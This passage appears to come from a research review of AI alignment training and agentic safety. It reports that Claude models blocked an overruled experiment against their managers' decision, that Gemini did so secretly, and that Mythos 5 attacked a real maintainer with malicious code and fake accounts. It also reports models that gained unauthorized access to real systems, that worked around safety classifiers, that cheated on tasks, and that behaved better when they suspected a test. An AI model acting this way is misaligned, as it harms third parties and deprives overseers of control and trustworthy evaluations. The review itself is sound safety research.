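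The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe themselves. This gap remained in Opus 4.5, so a model can learn the constitution well without fully applying it to itself.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how documents affect later training. Its forum version describes two models that learned the same cheese preferences from identical chats. One had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Each model then applied the value from its documents more widely. Li and colleagues also used such documents to substantially reduce agentic misalignment.

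### Unused tools and later reinforcement learning

Anthropic's third remedy changed the tasks used in reinforcement learning. The original tasks mostly contained a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with little or no system prompt. The researchers kept the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping would be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation.

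The misbehaviour rate on the honeypots then fell noticeably faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" in their results, though in their introduction they describe a substantial reduction. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed. It does suggest an easy precaution, since a developer can add tool descriptions to existing safety prompts without building a working environment for an agent.

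To see whether earlier gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training, and the other three were also trained on the constitutional documents and then on different kinds of chat data. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start of this stage continued to behave better throughout it.

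OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about misaligned AIs had similar scores to models trained on documents about aligned ones.

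The two companies used different documents, models and tests, but the difference in their later training may matter most. Anthropic's reinforcement learning had the same aim as its documents, while OpenAI's reasoning training had another purpose. Nobody has yet shown that the benefit of such documents survives a long run of reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a later project on automating safety training, did not test persistence through extensive training on other tasks either.

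### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own small and medium-sized models, with its own tests and training systems. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently and that undocumented details may matter. Studies by other researchers support the diagnosis more than they support the particular remedies.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compares text-only chatbots with agents that could carry out financial transactions. Both had the same prompts and rules in 1,500 generated scenarios, so the main difference between them was tool access. Yu concludes that tool access was a primary cause of safety violations. Agents also found ways around the rules without being prompted to. The study covers only one kind of task, but its paired design isolates the effect of tools better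 than Anthropic's comparisons do.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one model simulates the tools and another grades the agent's safety and helpfulness. The researchers had expected existing models to act safely until further training for helpfulness made them less safe. Instead, they first had to train the models for safety as agents, which made them much safer. The main finding was that the effect of this safety training can persist through later training for helpfulness. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites the result as support for the hypothesis that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents, though it supports that only indirectly.

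Researchers were already working on agent-specific training before Anthropic published its study. *AgentAlign* (2025) noted that few projects had trained agents for safety, and generated new data involving tools and several steps of reasoning. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents in a simulated environment to resist both malicious users and malicious text returned by tools, without losing their ability to complete harmless tasks. This is a more direct remedy than training on difficult advice, but it requires a working environment, and the paper's tests covered the same two threats as the training.

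### New failures in newer models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures that the older tests would miss. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on a model, and its managers have overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

| Claude model | Runs with an unauthorized but disclosed intervention |
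|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 |

The Claude models blocked or changed the experiment in 39 of 100 runs, but always told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly blocked or changed it in 11 of 20 runs. A model that never acted secretly in its 20 runs could still have a true rate of secret action of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying it on particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn against using it to rank models. Still, a perfect score on the blackmail test did not mean that Claude would accept a decision it disagreed with.

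These scenarios are all constructed, and a model might behave differently when the consequences are real. An incident in July 2026 made this objection less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

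Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation.

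After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it simply resumed its task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. A further section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped most attacks, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked after acknowledging the harm when asked directly, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

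This result is awkward for training on difficult advice, which teaches a model to judge a dilemma well when someone asks about it. Mythos 5 could make the right judgment but still didn't act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not check this because they lacked details of the training.

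Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no further cases as serious. In Anthropic's analysis, the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Milder cases occurred in other tests and in Anthropic's internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions an agent that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

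### System cards and models that suspect a test

Anthropic publishes a system card with its test results for each new model. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing its greater uncertainty. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers to complete a task.

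The cards now report chat and agent safety separately, and the results can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on the standard harmlessness tests as broadly comparable to Opus 5's. But when run as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so part of the change may be a general shift towards helping.

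Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's rerun of the July incident. This may be a real improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of it came from the model suspecting that someone was testing its alignment. According to Claude's constitution, the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Suspicion of being tested has become more common in the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. Such signs appeared to affect a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how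 much better or worse this made the model behave.

In a small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, and they cover one artificial task. But if Fable 5.2 reacts similarly when it works out for itself that it is being tested, its test scores will make it look better behaved than it is in ordinary use.
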